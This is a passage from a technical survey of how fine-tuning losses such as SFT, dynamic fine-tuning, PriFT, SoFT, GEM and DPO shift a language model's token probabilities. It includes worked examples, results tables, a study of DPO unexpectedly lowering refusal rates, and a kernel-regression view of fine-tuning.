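| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The longer answer is still correct, but no training example raises its logit. Its probability falls more slowly as the residual shrinks, so each further tenfold drop takes about ten times as many steps.

Real datasets usually have one answer to each of many different prompts. Suppose that out of 1,000 similar questions, 700 have short answers and 300 have long ones, assigned at random. During the first epoch every example is new, so on average the training steps follow the gradient of the loss on the whole population of possible examples, where the split is 70 to 30. From the second epoch onwards the same pairs repeat, and the model can lower the training loss further by learning which question had which kind of answer. If it learns them all, it will give nearly all the probability to a short answer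 for 700 of the questions and to a long answer for the other 300.

If this certainty carries over to new questions, it makes the model overconfident. Suppose the model gives short answers a probability of 0.99 on new questions where 70% of good answers are short. Greedy decoding still picks the more common kind, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. But its average loss on those questions is 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives short answers a probability of 0.7.

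### Entropy, diversity and calibration after SFT

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. At the positions where SFT changed the model's predictions most, the base model's entropy was often high, and the fine-tuned model's was substantially lower. They measured this on text written by the fine-tuned model, and they note that the base model's entropy may be unusually high on such text, which would exaggerate the drop.

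Plain SFT doesn't always sharpen a model this much. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked entropy and the probability of the most likely token during training, and found that SFT left the distribution fairly flat compared with the other losses tested. The outcome should depend on how varied the answers are, how often they repeat and how confident the model was at the start. SFT on varied answers could even raise a confident model's entropy.

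A common test of diversity is to sample many answers to each question and count the questions that the model solves at least once. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each question on each try, it will solve about 97% of the questions at least once in 16 tries. A model that always solves the same 20% of questions and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but it will still solve only 20% of them in 16 tries.

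In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five mathematics benchmarks after one epoch of SFT on 100,000 worked solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy rose from 21.0% to 23.5%, while the share of questions solved at least once in 16 samples fell from 64.1% to 55.5%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy fell from 29.9% to 23.2%, and the share solved at least once fell from 66.4% to 55.0%. The Qwen3 result is weaker evidence of lost diversity, because a model that has simply become worse at mathematics will also solve fewer questions in 16 attempts.

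The headline averages also depend heavily on a few questions, because they give each benchmark equal weight even though AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved eight fewer AIME questions and five fewer AMC questions after SFT, and those losses account for 7.8 of the 8.6 points by which its average fell.

Calibration is harder to judge from these experiments. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Lower entropy shows that confidence has risen, but the rise is justified if accuracy has risen equally. A test of calibration therefore has to compare confidence with accuracy on questions outside the training set. Xie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Huang et al. that proposes using label smoothing to correct overconfidence after fine-tuning. Label smoothing moves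 a small part of the target probability from the example token to the whole vocabulary.

### SFT and reinforcement learning, token by token

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a math problem. Meng and colleagues compared its effects with those of SFT on Qwen2.5-32B. They had each fine-tuned model answer the AIME 2024 questions, then compared its next-token distribution with the base model's at every position in those answers. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69.

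RLVR left most positions almost unchanged. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one RLVR method, DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more restrictive one, SimpleRL. SFT changed noticeably more positions than DAPO, and by larger amounts. Its changes occurred throughout the answer, with a peak near the beginning.

The two kinds of training also differed in which tokens they promoted. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top-ranked tokens were already among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a base probability below 1%. SFT more often promoted tokens from outside the top three and tokens with a low base probability.

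One would expect this difference, since RLVR, like on-policy distillation, directly updates only the tokens that the model samples.

Meng and colleagues found the same contrast in the parameters. They used the same number of examples and training steps for both methods, and divided the total size of the parameter changes by the total size of the parameters. This ratio was 2.4 times as large after SFT as after RLVR for Qwen2.5-32B, and 6.9 times as large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

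The token comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the SFT answers came from a different model with its own style, while RLVR used Qwen's own answers. SFT on correct answers sampled from Qwen would probably change fewer positions.

A larger number of changes doesn't mean a larger effect on accuracy either. In another experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but SimpleRL chose the next token at some positions where the two models disagreed. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to SimpleRL's own level of about 25%. The researchers ran this test only on models trained with RLVR, so the results don't show how many of SFT's more numerous changes matter.

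### One formula for the training target

Researchers have proposed many changes to the SFT loss that are meant to limit unwanted sharpening or protect what the model already knows. Xie and colleagues describe most of them by the target distribution that they set at each position:

Q(v) = γ · 1[v = t] + (1 − γ) · r(v)

Here t is the example token, γ is a number from 0 to 1, and r is a distribution over the possible tokens. Ordinary SFT has γ = 1. A smaller γ gives the example token less weight in the target, and r determines where the rest of the target probability goes.

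Multiplying a token's loss by a weight w between 0 and 1 is equivalent to setting γ = w and using the model's own current distribution as r. A low weight therefore makes the update from the example smaller but adds no information about which other tokens would be better. If t is the only token that ever follows this context in the data, any positive weight still pushes its probability toward 1, because the target for t stays above the model's current probability until that probability reaches 1.

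With a fixed r, training stops earlier. Label smoothing sets r to the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. If γ is 0.9 and the model fits the target exactly, it will pick a token uniformly at random about one time in ten, unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. r can also be the original model's distribution, which gives most of the remaining probability to plausible continuations. That choice is equivalent to adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

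### Dynamic fine-tuning

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) weights each token by the model's current probability for it, so γ = p(t). Xie and colleagues calculate that the target for the example token is then 2p(t) − p(t)². If the token's probability is 0.9, the target is 0.99, close to the target in ordinary SFT. If its probability is 0.1, the target is only 0.19. DFT adds almost no computation because the model has to compute p(t) anyway.

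On some datasets, DFT gives much higher accuracy than ordinary SFT. Two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath, a collection of worked mathematics solutions. Accuracy averaged about 24% with ordinary SFT in both studies, while with DFT's weighting it averaged 36% in one and 37% in the other.

DFT's advantage over SFT can reverse with different data. When Xie and colleagues trained the same model on OpenR1, a set of checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, it scored 40.6% after SFT and 32.2% with DFT's weighting. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.4% after SFT and 38.6% with DFT's weighting. DFT gives little weight to every unlikely token, including those with something the model hasn't learned yet.

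DFT also changes where a long training run ends. Return to the two answers in proportions of 70 to 30, and let p be the model's probability for "Paris." Examples with that answer push its logit up by 1 − p, and DFT multiplies the push by p. The other examples push it down by p, and DFT multiplies this by 1 − p, the model's probability for the longer answer. The average push is

0.7 p(1 − p) − 0.3 p(1 − p) = 0.4 p(1 − p)

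This is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Under ordinary SFT the model settles at 70 to 30, but under DFT the probability of the more common answer keeps rising towards 1.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that training fully optimises the loss before it updates the weights. Each round multiplies the model's current distribution by the data distribution and rescales the result. If the two answers start at 50% each, the probability of "Paris." rises to 70% after one round, 84% after two and 98.6% after five. In the limit, all the probability goes to the most common token in the data, provided that no other token is equally common and the original model gave it some probability. A real run never optimises the loss fully between updates, but the two-answer calculation shows that small steps lead to the same result.

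Wang and colleagues explain the sharpening differently, as a loop that amplifies the model's initial preferences. A token with a high probability gets a large weight, which raises its probability and therefore its next weight. To measure this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions. They took the answer tokens from 64 other examples and sorted them into five groups by their original probability. Probabilities in the groups that started highest moved close to 1, while those in the lowest group moved towards 0. Ordinary SFT had the same effect, but more weakly.

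The two explanations can both be right on different time scales, although one predicts that the most common answer in the data will end up most probable and the other that the model's initial favourite will. Suppose "Paris." makes up 70% of the answers but starts with a probability of only 0.001. In the free-logit model with a step size of 0.1, ordinary SFT raises it to 0.5 in about 60 steps. DFT takes nearly 13,000, because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny at the start. In a run of realistic length, the model's initial preference could easily decide the outcome, although the most common answer in the data would eventually become the most probable.

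### Weights from a frozen model

PriFT stops the loop by computing each token's loss weight with a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. The simplest version, PriFT-prob, uses the frozen model's probability for the example token as the weight. It differs from DFT only in which model's probability it uses, so comparing the two isolates the effect of updating the loss weights during training.

PriFT-mass keeps or drops each token instead of weighting it. It adds up the probabilities of the example token and all tokens no more likely than it, and keeps the token if the total is at least one half. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, only the most likely token passes. With 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the top two pass. This rule keeps plausible tokens at positions where the original model was unsure, even though PriFT-prob would give those tokens a low weight.

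The table gives Wang and colleagues' results on the five mathematics benchmarks. "Any" is the percentage of questions solved at least once in 16 samples.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
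| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 | 39.2 | 65.6 |

Qwen3-8B-Base had almost the same average accuracy after PriFT-prob as after DFT, but the share of questions it solved at least once was 6.4 points higher after PriFT-prob. This is fairly direct evidence that updating the weights narrows the range of answers. DFT also left a large fraction of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's token predictions with almost no entropy, while both versions of PriFT preserved a broader spread.

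Freezing the weights helps less if they come from a model that has already had some fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues took the weights from a model fine-tuned with DFT on just 2,000 examples, the benefit dropped substantially.

PriFT needs one extra forward pass over the training data and stores only one number per token. Wang and colleagues estimate that the extra pass adds a third to the computation of a one-epoch run and a sixth to that of a two-epoch run. The method's main weakness is that it relies on what the model already knows, and they leave tasks that pretraining does little to support for future work.

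Fixed weights prevent the runaway sharpening of DFT, but they don't make the model reproduce the data distribution. Hu and colleagues prove that the best distribution under fixed weights is proportional to the data distribution times the frozen model's distribution. If two answers make up 70% and 30% of the data and the frozen model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.14 and 0.24. Training therefore ends at 37% and 63%, and the model still prefers the answer that is less common in the data. If the frozen model already matches the data at 70% and 30%, training sharpens the split to 84% and 16%.

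Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT) tries to get better weights from the same frozen model by showing it the correct result. For a mathematics problem, the prompt to the frozen model includes the final answer, while the model in training sees only the problem. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals

original probability of the token × P(result | text including the token) / P(result | text before it)

Suppose a token has an original probability of 0.2, and choosing it raises the frozen model's probability of the correct result from 0.3 to 0.6. Its weight is then 0.4. A token that makes the correct result less likely gets a lower weight than it would in PriFT.

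Hu and colleagues report that SPFT did better than SFT and the other weighting methods in their main tests on mathematics and programming. It made the model more confident than SFT did, but kept it much closer to the original model than DFT did. SPFT needs a known result for every example. For programming tasks, showing the frozen model the full solution would have revealed the tokens it was scoring, so the researchers instead used rules to extract hints about the algorithm and data structures.

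### Soft targets

*SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains toward a target distribution that gives the example token a minimum probability and otherwise changes the original model's distribution as little as possible. If the token's probability is already above the minimum, the target is the original distribution. Otherwise, the target raises it to the minimum and scales down the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor.

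Take the earlier four-token example. If C is the example token and the minimum is 0.60, the SoFT target is

| Token | Original probability | SFT target | SoFT target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.298 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.085 |
| C | 0.06 | 1 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0.017 |

In the general formula, r is the original distribution and γ is 0.574, just enough to bring C up to 0.60. Because the target is fixed, training does not push the probability of C all the way to 1, even if the same example appears in every epoch. The researchers choose the minimum separately for each answer so that the target closes a set fraction of the gap between the original model and the SFT target.

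Jing and colleagues trained models on mixtures of tasks with answers from several teacher models. They scored each model by the geometric mean of its results on eight benchmarks, four of which differed from the training tasks.

| Model and tasks | Before training | SFT | DFT | PriFT-mass | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reasoning | 50.8 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 62.9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
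| Qwen3-8B, tool use and other agent tasks | 30.1 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 36.9 |

SoFT had the highest score in all three settings, and its models moved only about a tenth as far from the original as those trained with SFT. But staying close to the original can limit learning. On TMax, one of the agent benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 7.3% before training, 9.3% after SoFT and 16.0% after SFT. SoFT also needs the original model's distribution at every position, which the researchers approximate by keeping only the most likely tokens. For each type of task, they had to tune the fraction of the gap to close.

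Xie and colleagues take the alternatives partly from a teacher model. Their method, Target-SFT, sets γ = p(t), as DFT does, but its r combines the current model's distribution with the teacher's. An unlikely example token therefore still gets little weight, but the model can learn from the teacher at that position. Target-SFT had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested, including those where DFT's weighting did worse than SFT. It requires a suitable teacher whose token probabilities are available, which rules out many commercial models. The scores are averages over single samples, so they don't show whether the method preserves diversity.

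### Preserving diversity with GEM

GEM is a 2025 method that changes which competing tokens lose probability. As Xie and colleagues write it, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy minus a second cross-entropy, whose target is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution:

s(v) = p(v)^(1/β) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/β), with β < 1

The difference between the two gradients is s(v) − 1[v = t], which is the SFT residual with the sharpened distribution s in place of the model's own. The table compares the pushes on the logits in the four-token example when C is the target and β is 0.5.

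| Token | Probability | SFT push | GEM push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.06 | +0.94 | +0.99 |
| D | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.003 |

GEM lowers the logit of the strongest competitor more than SFT does and barely changes the logits of less likely alternatives. It also nearly stops updating the logits once the example token is clearly more likely than the alternatives. In the earlier run with only "Paris." in the data, SFT took about 500 steps to raise the example token's probability from 0.70 to 0.99, while GEM with β = 0.5 would take about 24,500.

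GEM needs no second model, and its extra calculation uses logits that the model has already computed. However, it fits the data less exactly. With β = 0.5 and two answers that appear in the data in a 70 to 30 ratio, the model's probabilities settle at about 60 to 40. Xie and colleagues include GEM in their framework, but only by adding a negative term to the formula, and they didn't test it against the other methods.

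### Where the losses lead

The table shows the losses applied to the two-answer example when the original model gives "Paris." a probability of 0.20. The last two columns give the probability that "Paris." approaches in the free-logit model with unlimited training.

| Loss | γ | Source of the alternatives | Data 70 to 30 | Only "Paris." in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | None | 0.70 | 1 |
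| DFT | Current probability | Current model | 1 | 1 |
| PriFT-prob | Original probability | Current model | 0.37 | 1 |
| SFT with an equally weighted KL penalty | 0.5 | Original model | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| SoFT, minimum 0.60 | Enough to reach the minimum | Original model | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GEM, β = 0.5 | 1 | Current model, minus its sharpened copy | 0.60 | 1 |

Only ordinary SFT reproduces the 70 to 30 split. When the dataset has a single answer, the KL penalty and SoFT keep some probability on the longer answer because it was already likely under the original model. They couldn't supply a good alternative that the original model had never learned.

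Developers can also collect several good answers to each prompt, which Xie and colleagues count as another way of changing the target. Ordinary SFT then trains the model to keep probability on all of them, while DFT would still concentrate it on the most common one.

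## What happens when training lowers an answer's probability

SFT raises the probability of its example answers, but other kinds of training lower the probability of particular answers. Preference methods train a model on pairs of answers and penalise the worse one. Some unlearning methods reverse the SFT loss on text that the model should forget. Lowering one answer's probability raises the combined probability of all the others, but the loss doesn't specify which of them become more likely.

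### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used preference method. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

L = −log σ(βD), where D = log [P(y⁺)/P_ref(y⁺)] − log [P(y⁻)/P_ref(y⁻)]

P is the model's probability for the answer given the prompt, and P_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model after SFT. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant.

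Ren and Sutherland show that DPO multiplies each token's SFT residual by β(1 − a) in the preferred answer and by −β(1 − a) in the rejected answer. Here a = σ(βD), and D is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so a is 0.5. As D grows, a approaches 1 and both multipliers approach 0.

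The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose both start at a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the preferred answer to −120 and the rejected answer to −160. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, although the preferred answer's probability has shrunk by a factor of e²⁰.

### The four-token example in reverse

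In the free-logit model, a step that lowers token t's probability is an SFT step with the sign reversed. To first order, any other token v gains probability if p(v) + p(t) is greater than S, the sum of the squared probabilities, and loses probability if p(v) + p(t) is less than S. The table shows the exact results for the earlier four-token example with a step size of 0.1.

| Token | Before | After lowering C | After lowering A |
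|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.715 | 0.690 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.194 | 0.207 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

When the step lowers C's probability, only A gains probability. About half of A's gain comes from C, and the rest comes from B and D, which the step didn't penalise. Their logits rise slightly, but A's logit rises much more. When the step lowers A's probability instead, all three other tokens gain, and B gets about 77% of what A loses.

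When the step against C is repeated, the push stays close to its full size however unlikely C becomes, whereas an SFT residual shrinks as the model learns its target. A's probability rises to about 0.92 after 20 steps and about 0.995 after 50, by which point B's has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.004. In the earlier example with only "Paris." in the data, SFT needed about 500 steps to raise a probability from 0.70 to 0.99. The factor 1 − a in DPO limits the push, but simply reversing the SFT loss provides no such limit.

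### What is proved about the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this movement of probability onto the most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove that in a classifier with only its output layer trained, which behaves like the free-logit model, the penalised label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains probability.

The second result holds for any step size. The step raises the logit of every label except the one being lowered, in proportion to each label's probability, so the most likely of these labels gets the largest increase. Its probability grows relative to that of every other label, and because the probabilities add up to one, it must rise.

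The effect on the remaining labels depends on the starting distribution. If it is uniform, they all gain equally. Otherwise, Ren and Sutherland describe only trends. Likely labels tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and this squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the penalised label is less likely. For small steps, the dividing line S − p(t) explains these trends. A more concentrated distribution has a larger S, and a less likely penalised label has a smaller p(t), so in both cases the line tends to be higher, with fewer labels above it.

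The 50-class toy classifier from the paper's SFT analysis illustrates this. When the distribution was nearly flat, lowering one class's probability spread that probability evenly over the others. In a second distribution, where a few classes had most of the probability, lowering the most likely class moved probability to the other likely ones and left the rest almost unchanged. But lowering a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised only the most likely class, and even the other fairly likely classes fell sharply. The training steps were large, so the sizes of these changes don't show how large they would be in ordinary fine-tuning.

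### Lowering a token that is already likely

RRV and colleagues prove a related result for the penalties that reinforcement learning applies to failed answers. If N tokens share almost all the probability about equally and one of them is penalised, then to first order, nearly all the probability it loses goes to the other N − 1.

Suppose four tokens each have a probability of 0.245 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.02. When a training step lowers the probability of one of the four, the other three together gain about 99.95% of what it loses. All three rise because the penalised token was itself likely, whereas B fell in the example above.

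RRV and colleagues regard this as useful. If the likely tokens begin different ways of solving a problem, penalising one makes the others more likely, and the model may learn to combine these approaches. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 solutions to each question, all using different approaches. The model then gave one answer to each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, and 7 of the answers (23.3%) combined several approaches. After reinforcement learning, 17 did (56.7%). The result fits their theorem but doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, since reinforcement learning also rewarded successful answers.

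### Where the probability went during DPO

Ren and Sutherland also tracked their 14 kinds of answer during DPO. The training answers came from a fixed dataset rather than from the model, so the model may have assigned a low probability to both answers in a pair.

Almost every tracked answer became less likely. The rejected answer's probability fell fastest. The preferred answer's probability typically rose at first and then fell, but more slowly than that of its paraphrases. Those paraphrases fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected answer, as one would expect if the kernel spreads part of each update to similar text. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers kept growing, as DPO's loss requires.

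Whole answers are too unlikely to show where the probability went, so Ren and Sutherland looked at single token positions. They used teacher forcing on the preferred answer and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position. The sum of these log-probabilities rose by 50 within eight epochs, from −113 to −63, while the log-probability of the trained answers rose by about 40 during SFT.

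For an answer of 50 tokens, a rise in total log-probability from −113 to −63 would mean that the most likely token's typical probability went from about 10% to about 28%. Ren and Sutherland call the sequence of most likely tokens the greedy response, but each token follows the preferred answer's words rather than the model's own earlier choices, so it isn't text that the model would write. The rise shows that the distributions became more concentrated, but not whether the favoured tokens formed a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

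The probabilities of the tracked answers also fell faster in DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one, with the same learning rate in both stages. The squeezing effect predicts this, because longer SFT makes the model's predictions more concentrated and can leave the rejected answer less likely.

### Training on both answers first

If penalising unlikely answers causes the damage, making the rejected answers likely before DPO should reduce it. In the four-token example, suppose SFT first raises C's probability to 0.45, leaving A at 0.41, B at 0.12 and D at 0.02. C is now the most likely token, and a small training step that lowers its probability raises the probability of every other token.

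Ren and Sutherland tested this by adding the rejected answers to the SFT data. They trained one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on the preferred answers alone and another on both the preferred and rejected answers, each for two epochs, and then ran the same DPO stage on both copies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which copy gave the better answer to each of about 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the copy trained on both kinds of answer.

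| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected, because it had been trained to give rejected answers. After four epochs of DPO, both judges clearly preferred it. Also as predicted, the probabilities of the tracked answers fell more slowly than in the ordinary run, and the log-probability of the greedy response dropped when DPO began and ended lower.

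The remedy also doubled the number of SFT examples. A control that added the same number of good answers instead would show whether the rejected answers themselves caused the improvement. The judges didn't compare answers that had degenerated into repetition. Ren and Sutherland found fewer of these with the remedy, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

Other methods directly limit how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected answers. SLiC, for example, stops separating two answers once the gap between them reaches a set size. Ren extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and proposes a way to identify tokens in failed answers that training shouldn't penalise.

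### When the two answers are similar

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation for why the probability of preferred answers falls. They call this fall likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

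In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After an epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
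|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

Earlier papers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the length of the answers. This experiment shows that none of these is necessary, since each run used one prompt and one-token answers.

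The squeezing effect can't explain the result either. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the model's probabilities cancel when DPO subtracts one residual from the other. This leaves an upward push on the preferred token and an equal downward push on the rejected one. In the free-logit model, the preferred token would therefore always gain probability.

The preferred token's probability can fall in a real model because the training step also moves the context vector, in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each output vector is a single number on a scale from negative to affirmative, with "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and only the context vector changes. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" then moves the context vector by −1 − (−2) = +1, in the affirmative direction.

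| Token | Output vector | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The loss still falls, because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times. Training the output matrix would also push "No" up directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

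### A measure of similarity for longer answers

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the context vectors. Let h⁺ be the sum of the context vectors at all positions of the preferred answer, and h⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − |h⁺|²

The inner products come from the output matrix's part of the eNTK. The first term estimates how much training against the rejected answer also lowers the preferred answer's probability, and the second estimates how much training on each of the preferred answer's tokens raises the probability of the others. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The derivation treats every context vector as a free parameter, and the score uses 1 in place of the coefficients that depend on the model's predictions.

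To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the examples in two preference datasets, then trained models on subsets of 512 examples from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the change in the preferred answers' log-probability followed the order of the subsets exactly, from the largest fall in the highest-scoring subset to a rise in the lowest-scoring one. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their final context vectors predicted the changes.

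Length may account for part of this success. Almost all pairs of context vectors have a positive inner product, so a rejected answer that is longer than the preferred one tends to get a high score. If every inner product were 1, a preferred answer of 20 tokens and a rejected one of 30 would score 600 − 400 = 200, regardless of what the answers meant. By contrast, a larger difference in length raises the edit count, which makes the answers count as less similar.

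### Training to refuse that reduces refusals

The main experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, each model wrote two answers. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on test requests were similar.

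For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was penalising one refusal in favour of another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of examples with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. DPO on these examples prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but above 15%, refusal rates fell again. The smaller dataset could explain why the model changed less, but not why it refused more often.

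### How the two accounts fit together

Both accounts explain how DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, and in both, the probability can go to text that appears in neither answer. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible. The squeezing effect occurs only when the two answers have different contexts, because otherwise the pushes cancel. In longer answers, the contexts are different after the first word where the answers differ, so both mechanisms can operate at once.

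Squeezing and displacement through similar representations lead to different predictions about which training pairs are dangerous. Squeezing should be worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, and it raises the probability of whatever was already most likely. Displacement can happen with likely rejected answers too, and it can raise the probability of a token that started with little. The models in the refusal experiment had written the answers themselves, so the low probability of a rejected answer is a poor explanation for the result. Adding those answers to the SFT data would probably have helped little.

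SFT on both answers is therefore more promising when the rejected answers come from another source and the model gives them low probability, and filtering is more promising when the two answers in a pair are too similar. Independently varying the rejected answer's probability and its similarity to the preferred answer would show how much each contributes.

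## Fine-tuning as kernel regression

The one-step formula uses the kernel at the model's current parameters, which change at every step, so predicting a whole run would normally require recomputing the kernel each time. If the kernel hardly changes during fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model's kernel is enough for the whole run. With a squared loss, a single formula then gives the output for any prompt at any point in training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested this simplification on a language model and found that it held, by fairly lenient standards, for 8 of 14 classification tasks.

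### The linearised model

The linearised model is the first-order Taylor approximation of the network around its pretrained parameters θ₀:

z_lin(x; θ) = z(x; θ₀) + J₀(x) (θ − θ₀)

J₀(x) is the Jacobian of the logits at θ₀. The output is linear in the parameters but not in the prompt x, because the pretrained network still computes z(x; θ₀) and J₀(x).

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its output is their product. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 1 and the gradient, (b, a), is (1, 1). The linearised output is 1 plus the changes in the two weights.

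| Increase in each weight | True output | Linearised output | Gradient | Kernel (a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | (1.1, 1.1) | 2.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | (2, 2) | 8 |

For the small change, the linearised output is off by less than 1%, although the kernel has grown by 21%. For the large change, both approximations fail.

A network with many weights can change its output a lot while each weight moves very little. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that with random starting weights and a small enough learning rate, training follows the linearised model more closely as the network gets wider. When they trained small networks of different widths on 128 MNIST images, the relative change in the kernel during training was roughly inversely proportional to width.

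The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights in a network of limited width. Another weakness is that a linearised model's features, the gradients in J₀, never change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that theories based on linearised models therefore often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

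### Solving a whole training run

Suppose each training example has one output number and one target number, and the loss is half the squared difference between them, summed over the examples. Let g(t) be the list of gaps, target minus output, at training time t. Each gap pushes its own output towards the target, and the kernel passes part of that push on to the other examples. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, then

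dg/dt = −η K g, so g(t) = exp(−ηKt) g(0)

K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples. Its eigenvectors are patterns of gaps that keep their shape during training and only shrink. If λ is a pattern's eigenvalue, its size at time t is

starting size × exp(−ηλt)

Training therefore removes the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 shrinks at a hundred times the rate of one with an eigenvalue of 0.1. When training proceeds in separate steps, each pattern is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If η exceeds 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue, that pattern grows instead of shrinking.

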